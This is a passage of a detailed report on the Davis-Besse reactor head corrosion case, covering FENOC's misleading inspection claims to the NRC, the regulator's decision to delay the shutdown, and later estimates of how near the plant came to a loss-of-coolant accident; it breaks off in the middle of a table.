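Siemaszko's attached table gave each nozzle one of three labels for 1998 and 2000. "No leak recorded" meant the nozzle was on the video. "No leak observed" meant the inspection had been satisfactory and needed no video record. "Flange leak evident" meant acid had hidden the nozzle. The last label was the most misleading because it presented a failure to see the nozzle as a finding about where the acid had come from.

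The table had no results for individual nozzles for 1996, only a footnote that crews had inspected the entire head. Siemaszko had not seen the head that year and relied on what others told him. Goyal, who had run the inspection, testified that he told Siemaszko it had not covered all the nozzles. In his report from the time, Goyal estimated that the inspection had covered 50 or 60 per cent of the head.

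### What the videos showed

Melvin Holmberg, an NRC reactor inspector, later reviewed all the tapes and identified each nozzle by number. He counted how many appeared on the video and how many he could see well enough for the "qualified visual examination" that the bulletin called for.

| Inspection | Nozzles FENOC claimed to have viewed | Nozzles visible on the video | Nozzles fit for a qualified visual examination |
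|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 | 23 | 5 |

*All figures are out of 69 nozzles.*

The appeals court noted that FENOC's letter "did not differentiate" between viewing a nozzle and giving it a qualified examination. A nozzle could be in view while its base, where a leak would appear, was hidden by acid or by the camera's angle. It is therefore fairer to compare FENOC's figures with the number of nozzles visible on the video than to treat the gap between 45 and 5 as the size of the falsehood in 2000. FENOC's figures were still too high, by 14 nozzles in 1996, seven in 1998 and 22 in 2000.

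A count based on videos could also miss something that an inspector saw but did not record, and the label "no leak observed" implied that this had happened. This defence is weak for 1996, because Goyal watched the head on a monitor and taped the entire inspection. It is not much stronger for 2000, when the acid kept the camera out of five openings. Holmberg testified that at one point the camera "appeared to bury itself in boric acid deposits".

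The stricter count matters more for safety because the NRC wanted to know whether any nozzle was leaking, and inspectors could not tell that by seeing only the part of a nozzle above a pile of boric acid.

### Seven and a half years

FENOC's main safety argument depended on the 1996 inspection. The company reasoned that all 69 nozzles had been free of leaks that spring, so no crack could have developed before May 1996. On a worst-case estimate, a crack through the wall and around the tube would need at least seven and a half years to grow beyond a safe size, which meant November 2003 at the earliest. The inspection was planned for April 2002, about a year and a half earlier.

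The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on counting crack growth from May 1996. To be sure that a nozzle would still be safe in April 2002, FENOC had to rule out any such crack that had begun before about October 1994. A clean nozzle in the 1996 video would have been evidence for that, but a nozzle hidden by acid or out of the camera's reach could already have been cracked for years. The 1996 inspection therefore could not support the argument for the nozzles that crews had not seen properly, of which Holmberg counted 41.

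Later inspections could have supported part of the argument, since a nozzle that was clean in 1998 would have had even more time left before it became unsafe. But even if the 28 nozzles Holmberg could assess in 1996, the 18 in 1998 and the five in 2000 were all different, they would add up to only 51, leaving 18 that nobody had examined adequately in any of the three years. The number of unexamined nozzles was probably higher, because the camera had trouble reaching the top of the dome every time.

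FENOC's figure of 65 nozzles left out nozzles 1 to 4, at the centre of the head, which it dealt with separately. The nozzles fit tightly into their holes, and leaking coolant can reach the surface only if a small gap opens around the nozzle when the reactor is hot. Structural Integrity Associates, an engineering firm, calculated for FENOC that the 65 nozzles would have a sufficient gap but that the central four might not. A leak at one of those four might leave no visible deposit, so finding none would not rule out a leak. FENOC told the NRC that these nozzles were "not risk significant" because no other plant had reported cracks around the nozzles at the centre of the head.

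This was a poor reason to leave them out, because if a leak at the centre might not be visible, it was more important to test those nozzles in some other way. Goyal had also told colleagues in March 2001 that the five central nozzles came from the same batch of metal as the cracked ones at Oconee's third reactor. Workers later found two cavities, both beside nozzles in this group.

On 15 November a colleague sent Geisen an updated version of the calculation, in which all 69 nozzles would have a gap. A visual examination of the central four would therefore have been worthwhile after all, and by the company's own account it had not done one. At a meeting with the NRC on 28 November, Geisen repeated that crews had inspected all but four nozzles in 1996 and did not mention the new result. The next day he presented the new result to FENOC's internal review board.

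Investigators never settled whether nozzle 3 was already leaking in May 1996. If it was not, FENOC's starting date happened to be safe for that nozzle, though the company had no way of knowing. The calculation dealt with the risk of a nozzle breaking off and did not cover the danger that was developing, which was acid dissolving the steel around the tube.

### Photographs and videos

NRC staff were still dissatisfied after another presentation on 24 October. FENOC sent two more letters on 30 October and another on 1 November. One of these letters, serial 2741, contained a risk analysis based on the 1996 inspection, and another, serial 2745, expanded on it. Both repeated the claims about 1996.

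Serial 2744, the other letter of 30 October, contained still pictures from the inspection videos. Siemaszko chose the pictures and Geisen wrote the captions. According to the introduction to the 1996 set, the pictures were "representative" and the head had been "relatively clean and afforded a generally good inspection". Allen Hiser, the NRC branch chief who reviewed the bulletin responses, testified that the pictures left out the large piles of acid that he later saw on the tapes. The letter also omitted the rust-coloured flows of 2000. The caption to one picture from that year described the acid behind nozzle 19 as "the extent of boron buildup on the head", but other images from the same inspection showed much more.

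One of the 1996 pictures showed a pile of acid near the top of the head. Geisen wrote in the caption that it had been "verified to not be active or wet" and so did not threaten the steel. He told investigators that he got this from Edward Chimahusky, an engineer. But Chimahusky had inspected the flanges above the insulation, not the head below it, and testified that nobody had asked him about them for the bulletin responses. At trial, Geisen instead said the information came from a conversation in which Siemaszko had recalled talking with somebody else. Goyal, who had inspected the head in 1996, testified that nobody consulted him about the pictures.

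In the same caption, Geisen wrote that the acid must have come from a flange because the nozzles at that spot were "not credited with leaking". This misused the calculation by Structural Integrity Associates, which had shown only that a leak from those nozzles might not reach the surface, not that the nozzles were sound.

On the evening of 8 November, Geisen showed parts of the videos to NRC staff. Hiser testified that Geisen held the remote control and skipped forward, stopping for a minute or five, and that "in retrospect" the staff had seen the good portions. Geisen testified that he had played the whole 1996 tape. Both agreed that Geisen could not explain what was on the screen, and Geisen said he had never watched the tapes in full. He arranged for Siemaszko to go through the tapes with the staff on 14 November.

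Geisen also showed part of the 1998 tape, which was worse. According to Hiser, Geisen then said that the 2000 tape was worse still, so he would not bother to show it. Someone trying to hide the tape would be unlikely to say that, and Hiser did not think at the time that Geisen was concealing anything. Hiser also testified that he had "no idea" whether Geisen had skipped the bad sections on purpose. But the 2000 tape was the most recent and the best evidence of the reactor's condition, and Geisen did not play it. When Hiser watched the tapes again during the 2002 investigation, he saw "a lot more boron than we had expected".

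### False, misleading or unchecked

Some of FENOC's statements were simply false. The clearest is the claim that crews had inspected the entire head in 1996. FENOC put this as "100% of nozzles" in serial 2744, although it gave the figure as 65 of 69 in serial 2741, sent the same day. The footnote to the nozzle table was also false. In it, FENOC said it could not match the 1996 pictures to particular nozzles because nobody had described the camera's position on the tape. Goyal had described the position throughout, using the numbers of the studs around the head, and Holmberg used this narration to identify the nozzles. Because the footnote gave a harmless explanation for the missing results, the NRC had no reason to ask for them.

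FENOC also wrote that the inspections had followed the plant's procedure for controlling boric acid corrosion. But Goyal had reported in 1996 that he could not fully carry out the procedure, because crews could not reach the whole head to inspect and clean it.

The first letter misled mainly by omission. Crews did find "some accumulation" of acid in 2000, and they cleaned the head as well as they could, as Terry Tabbert, a member of the cleaning team, testified. But the letter did not say how much acid remained, so a reader would picture a clean head. FENOC made that impression explicit in serial 2741, where it wrote that the cleaning was meant "to provide a clean head for evaluating future inspection results".

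FENOC made other statements to the NRC before anyone had checked them. These included the 100 per cent claim of 3 October, the claim of 11 October about "verified" nozzles, and the claim about "verified" dry acid in the photograph. All three were wrong or unsupported. FENOC gave the agency its conclusion first and had Siemaszko review the tapes afterwards. When his table did not support the conclusion, the company looked for an older inspection that would.

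The categories overlap. The NRC's accuracy rule covered all of these statements, but the criminal law only those made knowingly.

### What the public could see

Much of the company's exchange with the NRC took place in public. The meeting of 24 October, at which Geisen presented slides on the 1996 inspection, was public, and NRC staff recorded that the meeting of 28 November was too. For a meeting on 14 November, NRC staff filled in a form that required them to place the handouts "in the public domain as soon as possible", leaving out proprietary material (NRC, 2001). The 27 pages of handouts from 28 November appear in a public list kept by the NRC.

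The public record often lagged behind events. The NRC announced its decision on 4 December, but its summary of the late November meeting is dated 12 December. FENOC's follow-up to that meeting, listed as the NRC's *Supplemental Information in Response to Novenber 28, Meeting* (2002), was released on 1 January. The five serial letters were formally addressed to the agency's document desk, where staff also sent the meeting handouts. The letters probably reached the public in the same way, though how quickly is less clear.

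The call of 3 October and the video showing of 8 November involved only the company and NRC staff. Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station's *Supplemental Information Regarding Inspection Plans and Commitments* records some of what the two sides discussed by telephone in the last week of November, but by the time FENOC wrote it, the company had already sent all five letters that prosecutors later used.

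The evidence behind the claims stayed with the company. Geisen did not leave the videotapes with the NRC on 8 November. The condition reports, the June memorandum and the drafts with Goyal's objections were all internal records. Staff had described the lava-like acid and the trouble with access in the condition reports, which the NRC's resident inspectors could read at the plant but which were not available to the public.

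An outside engineer who read all the letters might have noticed that FENOC's account of its inspections kept changing, or that two letters with the same date gave different figures for 1996. The engineer would have needed the tapes to find out that both figures were wrong.

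## Why did the regulator let the reactor run past its own deadline?

On 21 November 2001, NRC staff sent the agency's five commissioners a draft order to shut Davis-Besse down by the end of the year. Eight days later they dropped it. FENOC had offered to shut the reactor down on 16 February 2002, six weeks earlier than planned, and the staff had agreed that a nozzle was unlikely to break off before then.

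The fullest account of the decision is a report dated 30 December 2002 by the NRC's inspector general, Hubert Bell. The engineer Vinod Arora (2013) attached it to *Davis-Besse*, an email about the plant. Bell, who was responding to a complaint from the non-profit Union of Concerned Scientists, concluded that the NRC's staff had allowed the delay largely to spare FENOC expense, and that they had in effect demanded proof of danger before they would act. The commissioners rejected almost all of these conclusions nine days later.

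### An order in preparation

The staff had chosen the deadline of 31 December for practical reasons. One engineer told Bell "there's no magical technical basis for it". The date gave operators five months either to inspect during a planned outage or to arrange an extra one. The staff knew that an extra outage would cost money and that crews and equipment were scarce. Another engineer thought there were only two sets of the necessary equipment in the country.

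The NRC began preparing early in case an operator refused. Its *FOIA/PA-2002-0229* (2002), a list of papers the agency later released, includes a white paper on issuing orders, dated 10 September, six days after FENOC's first letter. Draft paragraphs for an order followed on 1 October, and new versions circulated until at least 19 November. Managers kept talking to FENOC while they prepared an order, an approach they called a "dual track".

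FENOC told senior officials that an extra shutdown would be expensive, with a refuelling outage due a few months later. It also said a shutdown might strain the winter electricity supply in north-western Ohio and would expose inspectors to more radiation. Its technical case relied on its earlier inspections, but the NRC staff found the photographs too poor to justify an exception.

Evidence from other plants also weakened the company's case. On 19 November the NRC reminded FENOC that cracks had been found in all six other Babcock & Wilcox reactors, and that three of them had cracks running around a nozzle. The staff saw a "more than reasonable likelihood" that Davis-Besse had cracks too.

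Three days earlier, Samuel Collins, who directed the NRC's Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, had sent the draft order to William Travers, the agency's executive director. Collins wrote in the covering memorandum that it was "unacceptable" for a plant to run past the deadline without the inspections. The draft, prepared for his signature, contained the finding that "a potentially hazardous condition exists". The NRC's lawyers had no legal objection. Travers forwarded the draft to the commissioners on 21 November and told them that the staff would wait at least five business days before issuing it.

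### The guide the staff borrowed

The NRC had no guidance on when to shut down a plant that might be dangerous but had not demonstrably broken a rule. The staff turned to Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the agency had written for operators who want to change their licences. To use it, they had to find a "special circumstance". According to GAO, they found one in the inspection rules, which did not require operators to remove the insulation above the head. A plant could therefore follow those rules and still miss a leaking nozzle.

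The guide has five safety principles. The plant must comply with current regulations, keep several independent layers of protection (defence in depth) and preserve adequate safety margins. Any added risk must be small, and the operator must monitor the affected equipment.

For the fourth principle, the guide sets limits on increases in core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that would damage the fuel. The NRC normally refuses a change that would add 1 in 100,000 a year or more. It considers increases between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 if the operator supplies further analysis, and generally accepts smaller ones. The guide does not explain how to weigh the principles against each other, or what to do when a plant fails some of them.

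In mid-September the staff judged that Davis-Besse met only the first principle, which it did by complying with the inspection rules. Those rules were too weak to reveal a cracked nozzle, so the staff could not be sure that the layers of protection, the margins and the monitoring were adequate. They also thought the added risk was close to an unacceptable level and highly uncertain.

### Eight days in November

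The commissioners' technical assistants resisted the draft order, asking why a reactor that could run safely on 31 December could not do so the next day. One told Bell that the staff had made no case for "why January 5th was worse than December 31".

Around 27 November, on Collins's instructions, a senior manager telephoned FENOC's president. The manager said the order was with the commissioners and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade the NRC not to issue it. FENOC sent a list that afternoon.

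At a public meeting the next day, the company made five commitments:

- to shut down by 16 February instead of 30 March
- to examine every nozzle, both by eye and with tests that could find cracks in the metal
- to lower the temperature of the coolant leaving the reactor from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit
- to keep backup safety systems available by doing less maintenance on them while the reactor ran
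- to give operators extra training and dedicate staff to responding to an accident

FENOC said it could not start the refuelling outage earlier because the new fuel would not have arrived. At the same meeting, it presented its estimate that one to nine nozzles were already leaking, depending on the method of analysis, although its licence did not allow any to leak.

Afterwards Brian Sheron of the NRC met 12 to 16 colleagues for several hours. The agency could not give Bell any minutes or an attendance list, so he reconstructed the meeting from interviews. Sheron first asked whether to accept FENOC's offer or go ahead with the order, and three people voted for the order. He then asked whether anyone thought a nozzle would shoot out, or some other serious event would occur, before 16 February. Everyone agreed that this was unlikely.

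Collins spoke to the three dissenters the next day, and they said they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal objection. He then told the commissioners that the staff and the company had settled the matter. The anti-nuclear group NIRS complained in *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* that the staff had deliberated far longer over the order than over the compromise that replaced it.

On 30 November the staff explained their reasoning to the technical assistants. Their assessment of the five principles had almost reversed since September.

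| Principle | Mid-September | 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with regulations | Met | Not explicitly met |
| Layers of protection | Not met | Not explicitly met |
| Safety margins | Not met | Not explicitly met |
| Small increase in risk | Not met | Met |
| Monitoring | Not met | Not explicitly met |

GAO could not find out why the staff had changed their minds about the first principle. Their change of mind about the fourth mattered more, because afterward the staff were sure the plant met only one of the five principles, the one based on the estimate of added risk.

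FENOC's extra measures probably did little to lower that risk. One NRC official called them "window dressing", because running the reactor slightly cooler would hardly slow a crack over seven weeks. The staff gave more weight to the operator who would turn on emergency cooling by hand if a nozzle came out. They had assumed this person would have no other duties, but learned after approving the delay that FENOC meant to add the task to an operator's regular work. The two sides later reached an understanding, but Bell found no sign that the staff had redone their analysis.

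In its acceptance letter of 4 December, the NRC promised to explain its safety reasoning. It sent FENOC the explanation a year later and called the delay an "oversight". The staff argued that cracks would not grow appreciably in seven weeks. NRC rules require the reactor's pressure boundary to have an extremely low probability of failure, but the staff wrote that Davis-Besse did not need to conform strictly to that requirement.

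### Working out the risk

The staff multiplied two numbers to get their estimate. The first was how often a cracked nozzle would shoot out and leave a hole two to four inches wide, which they put at 0.02 times a year, or once every 50 years. The second was the chance that such an accident would damage the core, for which they used FENOC's figure of 0.0027, or about 1 in 370. The result was an added core damage frequency of 0.000054 a year, or about once every 18,500 years.

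The delay lasted 47 days, from 31 December to 16 February, so the added probability of core damage was:

0.000054 × 47/365 ≈ 0.000007, or about 1 in 144,000

The staff rounded this down to 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000. The same arithmetic gives a chance of about 1 in 390 that a nozzle would shoot out during the delay, whether or not the core was damaged. The staff had agreed this was unlikely, and by their figures it was, but 1 in 390 is hard to call extremely low.

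Three nuclear engineers, John Lee, Thomas Pigford and Gary Was, worked out where the figure of 1 in 50 came from as consultants to GAO. FENOC had started from the 16 leaking nozzles found at five similar reactors over about 15 reactor-years, or roughly 1.1 per reactor-year. It then allowed for the chance that its own inspections would have caught a leak. It assumed that 45 nozzles had been in view at all three inspections, five at two and 15 at only one, and that an inspector would miss a leak 5 per cent of the time. The result was 0.00258 ejected nozzles a year. FENOC had left out the four nozzles at the centre of the head, as it had in its letters.

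The NRC had nobody on its staff who could estimate the frequency independently. William Shack of Argonne National Laboratory had calculated a probability of nozzle failure for the agency, but the staff apparently considered his work too preliminary to use. Instead, the staff took FENOC's model, gave the inspections less credit, and got 0.034 a year, 13 times the company's figure. Jin Chung, an NRC analyst, then reduced this to 0.02 to "reflect best estimate". The consultants asked for a fuller explanation but had not received one as of February 2004.

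It is also unclear how much credit the staff gave the inspections. In their December 2002 explanation, they wrote that they had credited only the 1996 inspection, but in 2004 they told the consultants that they had given it no credit. If the 2002 account is right, the NRC's number depended on an inspection that FENOC had falsely described as covering almost every nozzle.

Whichever account is right, the staff's estimate was too high under the guide. FENOC's figures imply an added core damage frequency of about 0.000007 a year, which falls in the band where the NRC will consider a change after more analysis. The staff's figure of 0.000054 was more than five times the level at which the agency normally refuses a change, and it roughly doubled the plant's total estimated risk. The staff told the technical assistants that Davis-Besse met the fourth principle, but by their own estimate it did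 not.

### The staff's defence and the consultants' criticisms

NRC officials later argued that the guide's limit applied to the average over a whole year. The extra risk lasted seven weeks, or 13 per cent of a year, so the average would be about a tenth of the staff's figure and would fall in the middle band. The consultants called this reading "at best unusual". It is partly reasonable, because seven weeks of added risk are less dangerous than a permanent increase, and the staff were using the guide for a purpose its writers had not intended.

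But the NRC had another guide, Regulatory Guide 1.177, for operators who want to leave equipment out of service or untested for longer than their licences allow. Its suggested limit on the added probability over that period is 1 in 2 million. The staff's rounded figure of 1 in 200,000 was ten times too high for that guide as well. Two industry guides might have permitted a risk of this size if the operator took steps to manage it. FENOC's commitments might have qualified, but there is no record that the staff analysed how much they would reduce the risk.

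Officials also told GAO that the NRC had allowed much higher temporary risks at other plants. That may be true, but the staff did not record it as a reason at the time.

The consultants mainly criticized the staff for leaving out corrosion altogether. The staff had considered only cracks running around a nozzle, not the lengthwise ones that let acid reach the steel. The consultants thought the staff should have anticipated corrosion, because French plants had dealt with it from leaking coolant during the 1990s and American tests had shown how fast it could progress. An NRC official said the staff had not considered results from the Electric Power Research Institute because the institute had not "submitted" them. The institute replied that it had published the results in 1998 but had not formally submitted them because the NRC charged a fee for formal submissions.

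The staff had also not calculated a margin of error. They told the consultants they believed their results were accurate to within a factor of two or three, but gave no basis for this. The consultants thought the uncertainty was probably large enough to make the estimate "of questionable value".

The staff may have overestimated the chance of a nozzle shooting out, because the cracks that FENOC later found were milder than they had feared. But their calculation did not include the risk from the cavity.

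It is not known how much the estimate influenced the decision. Sheron told the consultants that it was a "calibration point" that would have mattered only if it had been wildly high or low. Other officials told GAO that they had accepted the February date largely because of the estimate. Another had ignored it but thought that many colleagues had taken it into account.

### The inspector general and the commissioners

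The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, answered Bell on behalf of all five commissioners on 8 January 2003. In his memorandum, *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2003), he accepted part of one of Bell's five findings and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". The agency sent the memorandum to the press two days later with its *Notice to Editors* (2003).

Bell had good evidence that the staff considered FENOC's costs. Collins discussed them with the company's president in November, and told Bell that the agency should consider an operator's "business case" as long as the plant stayed safe. The NRC had a formal goal of reducing unnecessary burdens on the industry. One manager wrote in an email that it would be "punitive" to close a plant at once and leave it idle for a month while it waited for inspection equipment.

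Meserve replied that the staff had considered cost only after agreeing unanimously that there was no significant safety concern. His reply left out the first vote, in which three people wanted to issue the order. The unanimous vote was on the narrower question of whether an accident was likely before 16 February. Collins had written in the draft order that he lacked "reasonable assurance" of safety, and a person can lack that assurance and still think an accident unlikely.

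Bell's wording also went further than his evidence. He wrote that a desire to reduce the cost to FENOC explained why the company "sought and staff allowed" the delay. Cost plainly explains why FENOC asked for it, but less clearly why the staff agreed. GAO found nothing in the agency's records to support or refute Bell on this point, and the records are too sparse to support Meserve's account of the staff's priorities either.

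Bell thought the staff had become preoccupied with defending the 31 December deadline and lost sight of their own finding that the plant needed inspecting. Meserve answered that the bulletin had always allowed an operator to justify a later date. In September 2002, Sheron had similarly complained to the public broadcaster Ideastream, for *Regulating the NRC* (2002), that a critic had misunderstood what the date meant.

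They were right about the bulletin, but an operator still had to give an adequate reason for waiting, and the staff had concluded in the draft order that FENOC had not. The assistants' question about early January was also a poor argument for delay. On the staff's figures, each week of operation added about one chance in a million of core damage. No single day made the reactor unsafe, but that would have been true of any deadline. The steady increase in risk was as much a reason to inspect sooner as to treat the date as unimportant.

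The NRC can order a plant to shut down when it lacks reasonable assurance that the plant is safe, but Bell reported that many of the staff were unwilling to act without absolute proof of a violation. Collins told him it was legally difficult to write an order without knowing for certain that the nozzles had cracked. GAO called the situation a "Catch-22" because the staff could not get that proof unless the reactor shut down for an inspection.

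Meserve suggested that Bell had confused two kinds of order. The staff would have needed to establish that there was a leak to act on a breach of the licence's ban on leaks. They had based the draft order on a potential hazard, which required no such proof. This is a fair account of the draft, but it makes the staff's hesitation harder to understand, because lack of proof was no reason to hold back if the agency did not need it. After its own interviews, GAO also concluded that the NRC had believed it needed more direct proof.

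One official told Bell that the agency worried about having to defend an order in court. That risk was probably small. FENOC's president said he had told Collins shortly before 21 November that the plant would shut down voluntarily before the deadline if the NRC's technical staff remained unconvinced, and that a telephone call would be enough. Collins confirmed that the company had said this.

**Collins's intentions.** Collins also told Bell that he had never been ready to issue the order, because he thought he lacked a regulatory basis. He said he had sent it up only to put the commissioners "on notice". Nothing in his memorandum suggested this. Meserve wrote that no senior official could remember Collins raising such doubts, and that the NRC would certainly have issued the order if FENOC had not justified a later date. The documents support Meserve, but his answer implies that the agency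 had grounds to close the plant and chose not to use them.

The finding about records was the one Meserve partly accepted. He agreed that the staff should have written down their reasons sooner and made sure they understood FENOC's commitments. He added that the confusion over the extra operator had not affected the risk assessment. That is plausible, because the staff's figure for the chance of core damage was close to the standard one for the plant and does not seem to have included any credit for the operator, even though the staff valued that measure most.

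### Did the inspection vindicate the decision?

Meserve's other main argument was that events had proved the staff right. When FENOC inspected the nozzles in 2002, it found 24 cracks in five of them. Only one crack ran around a nozzle, and it was 1.18 inches long and did not go through the wall. The staff had allowed for worse, so their prediction about the cracking was sound.

The fact that no nozzle shot out during the delay is much weaker evidence. Even if the true risk had been ten times the staff's estimate, the plant would have had a better than 97 per cent chance of getting through those 47 days without losing one. The inspection also showed that nine of the cracks went right through the metal and could leak, so the plant had been breaking the rule that the staff had felt unable to enforce without proof.

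Meserve said that criticising the staff in light of corrosion they had not known about was "Monday-morning quarterbacking". But Bell had left the corrosion out of his inquiry, so his findings don't rely on it. GAO was more cautious than its consultants. It did "not necessarily question the decision", given how little the NRC knew at the time and that no accident had happened. But it concluded that the process lacked credibility, and that the missing records made it impossible to judge whether the decision had been reasonable.

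Another problem with the commissioners' reliance on the experts' agreement is that FENOC had given those experts false information. Meserve wrote that the company had supplied the justification the bulletin asked for, and that Bell had not challenged the staff's assessment of it. But Bell was not endorsing that assessment. He had chosen not to examine whether the company's information was adequate because NRC investigators were already looking into that.

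The agreement of a dozen specialists would have been reassuring if each had checked the facts separately. But they all relied on the same company for information about the vessel head, so their agreement could not make up for errors in what it told them. That reliance helps to excuse them personally, since sound reasoning from false information can still lead to the wrong answer.

FENOC's inaccurate information only partly excuses the NRC. The NRC staff had already found FENOC's photographs inadequate, and in late November they were still debating how much credit its past inspections deserved. The NRC's task force thought that accurate information might have led to the discovery of the corrosion several months earlier. GAO agreed that this was possible, but noted that NRC officials already knew some of the facts and could have asked for the rest.

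The staff also had two strong reasons to issue the order, neither of which depended on trusting FENOC's account of 1996. The company had estimated that as many as nine nozzles were leaking, and the staff's own estimate of the added risk was above the agency's limit. Accurate inspection records would probably have raised both numbers.

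## How close did the plant come to an accident?

When Davis-Besse shut down in February 2002, only the cladding was holding back the coolant over about 16.5 square inches of the reactor head. Tests and models from Oak Ridge National Laboratory later suggested the cladding would have held for another 2 to 13 months. In a separate study, NRC analysts estimated that the plant's risk of core damage in the year before the shutdown was about 6 in 1,000, roughly 100 times its normal annual risk. Much of the estimated risk came from two defects in the emergency cooling systems that nobody knew about until later in 2002.

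### What would have followed a burst

If the cladding had burst, coolant would have rushed out through the hole and much of it would have flashed to steam. Engineers call this a loss-of-coolant accident. If the whole exposed patch had given way, the hole would have had the same area as a circle about 4.6 inches across. Control rods would have stopped the nuclear reaction, but radioactive decay would have kept heating the fuel, which would have overheated and melted without a steady supply of water.

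The plant had emergency systems for this, and the size of the hole would have determined which ones it needed. After a large break, the pressure in the reactor drops quickly. Water from the core flood tanks, which are connected to the vessel, empties into it, and then low-pressure pumps take over. After a smaller break, the pressure stays too high for those pumps, so high-pressure pumps have to supply the water at first. Meanwhile, the auxiliary feedwater system keeps the steam generators filled so they can carry heat away, and operators cool the reactor until the low-pressure pumps can work.

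At first, all the pumps draw borated water from a storage tank. By the time the tank runs out, the water that has escaped from the reactor has collected on the floor of the containment building. The pumps then switch to the emergency sump, a pit in that floor, and send the same water round again. This stage, called recirculation, has to continue for as long as the fuel needs cooling. The containment sprays, which cool the building's air and wash radioactive iodine out of it, draw on the same sump.

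The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) found that recirculation was the weak point. In the most likely route to core damage, a large hole opens, the control rods, flood tanks and low-pressure pumps all work, and cooling fails only after the switch to the sump.

### The sump and the pumps

FENOC found both defects while the reactor was shut down and empty of fuel. On 4 September 2002 it concluded that paint and other debris could have blocked the screen over the sump during an accident. Some of the paint in the building, there since the plant was built, did not meet the standard for surviving accident conditions, and the building also contained loose material such as insulation. A blocked screen would have disabled both sets of emergency cooling pumps and the containment sprays at the same time.

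On 22 October the company found a problem with the high-pressure pumps. Each pump lubricated one of its bearings with the water passing through it. During recirculation that water would have come from the sump, and even small amounts of fibre in it could have wrecked the bearing and other close-fitting parts. Laboratory tests confirmed that the pumps would have failed fairly quickly. The plant had operated with this design flaw from the beginning.

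Operators would have had few ways to recover from a blocked sump. They could not flush the screen backwards, and the plant had no procedure for a blockage. They might have refilled the storage tank from other tanks on site, using a procedure written for a different kind of accident, but nobody had trained for this or analysed whether it would work.

### How long would the cladding have held?

In its first estimates of the cladding's strength, the NRC assumed that the metal was sound and would fail only by stretching until it collapsed. Investigators then found cracks in the middle of the exposed patch, where the stress was highest. Robert Tregoning (2002), in *Initial plan*, a rough draft sent to colleagues at the NRC and Oak Ridge, warned that the existing estimate, though meant to be cautious, might be an upper limit.

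Oak Ridge tested how much pressure the cladding could withstand by bursting disks of it. *Update on Structural Integrity Assessment of Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head* (Thadani, 2004) describes 11 tests on specimens cut from the reactor vessel of a cancelled plant. Technicians machined away a six-inch circle of the thick steel to expose the cladding, then raised the pressure until the cladding failed. They left three disks intact and cut a two-inch flaw into each of the others, to depths between 10 and 85 per cent of the cladding's thickness.

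The laboratory eventually ran 13 tests, according to the summary of a later conference paper, *Experimental Program for Investigating the Influence of Cladding Defects on Burst Pressure*. The disks without flaws failed around their whole edge, as the collapse model predicted. The flawed disks tore through at the flaw, so the engineers had to replace that model with one based on tearing.

The disks had 28.3 square inches of exposed cladding, much more than at Davis-Besse, and lacked the weld that supported part of the exposed cladding at the plant. Oak Ridge therefore used the disks to check its method. It made its estimates with a computer model of the actual cavity and measurements of the plant's cladding.

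That cladding contained a network of small cracks extending about two inches. The longest unbroken crack was 0.66 inches, and the deepest points reached 0.1 inch, or 40 per cent of the way through. It was unclear whether to treat the network as one large crack or to count only its main part, so the engineers did both.

| How the engineers modelled the cracks | Pressure at which the cladding would fail (pounds per square inch) | Middle estimate |
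|---|---|---|
| One crack, 2 inches long and 0.1 inch deep | 2,700 to 3,300 | 3,000 |
| One crack, 0.66 inches long and 0.065 inches deep | 3,900 to 6,550 | 5,250 |

*Each range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.*

Thadani preferred the first version, which followed the engineering code's rules for groups of cracks. The cladding could have withstood 1.2 to 1.5 times the reactor's normal operating pressure of 2,165 pounds per square inch. The margin would have been smaller in a pressure surge, because the safety valves were set to open at 2,500. One of three outside reviewers checked the result with a method from the gas pipeline industry and got similar pressures.

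The plant's cladding also showed no sign of tearing. Mark Kirk (2004), in *Reports Detailing Structural Analysis of Corrosion Wastage at Davis Besse*, took this as strong evidence that it had not been about to fail. The lack of tearing is good evidence that the cladding had not reached its limit, but weaker evidence of how far away the limit was. In the burst tests, tearing began only near the maximum load and then went through the metal quickly, so cladding fairly close to failure could also have shown no tearing.

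Estimating the time left was harder because nobody had good data on how fast the cavity and the cracks were growing. Oak Ridge relied on expert opinion for both rates and assumed the cavity was still growing. In April 2004, Thadani reported a range of 2 to 13 months, with a middle estimate of five. In September, Kirk gave a range of 2 to 22 months without explaining the change.

In a note to the press, the NRC (2004) said these results showed that the reactor would probably have "continued to operate safely for several months", at least until its planned refuelling. The refuelling was due only six weeks after the actual shutdown, so the claim fits even the low estimate of two months. But avoiding an accident after that depended on someone finding the cavity during the outage. If the plant had restarted with the head still not fully cleaned, as in 2000, the next refuelling would have been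 about two years away, beyond even the longest of these estimates.

### Six chances in a thousand

The burst tests dealt with the cladding as workers found it. For the precursor analysis, the NRC's analysts estimated how likely an accident had been between February 2001 and February 2002, given everything that was wrong with the plant. They used experts' judgements of the cavity's size in February 2001 and simulated many ways the cavity and the cracks might have grown, without assuming that the cavity had to end up the size it did. In some simulations, the head failed before February 2002. The analysts also included the chance that a cracked nozzle would break off.

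| Size of break | Normal chance in a year | Estimated chance, February 2001 to February 2002 | Chance of core damage after such a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 33 | 1 in 6 |
| Medium | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 67 | 1 in 13 |
| Small | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 500 |

*The last column is calculated from the analysts' figures for the main accident sequences.*

Together, these figures imply a chance of about one in five that the head would have sprung a serious leak during the year. Most of the leaks would have been small, and the emergency systems would almost certainly have coped with them. Large breaks were much less likely but accounted for most of the risk of core damage. The analysts put the chance of a large break at 0.03, the chance that debris would then clog the sump at 0.2, and the chance that cooling could not continue despite the clogging at 0.8:

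0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.005

The next most important sequence began with a medium break. The analysts estimated a 6 per cent chance that operators would fail to cool the reactor fast enough to use the low-pressure pumps. In that case, the plant would have depended on the high-pressure pumps, which the analysts assumed were certain to fail once they drew water from the sump.

They also considered whether a pressure surge could burst the cladding. They put the chance at 2 in 1,000 after an ordinary disturbance, but treated it as certain if the control rods failed to shut the reactor down.

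The hidden defects made a large difference to the total, as the analysts found when they calculated the risk from each problem separately.

| What was wrong | Added chance of core damage over a year |
|---|---|
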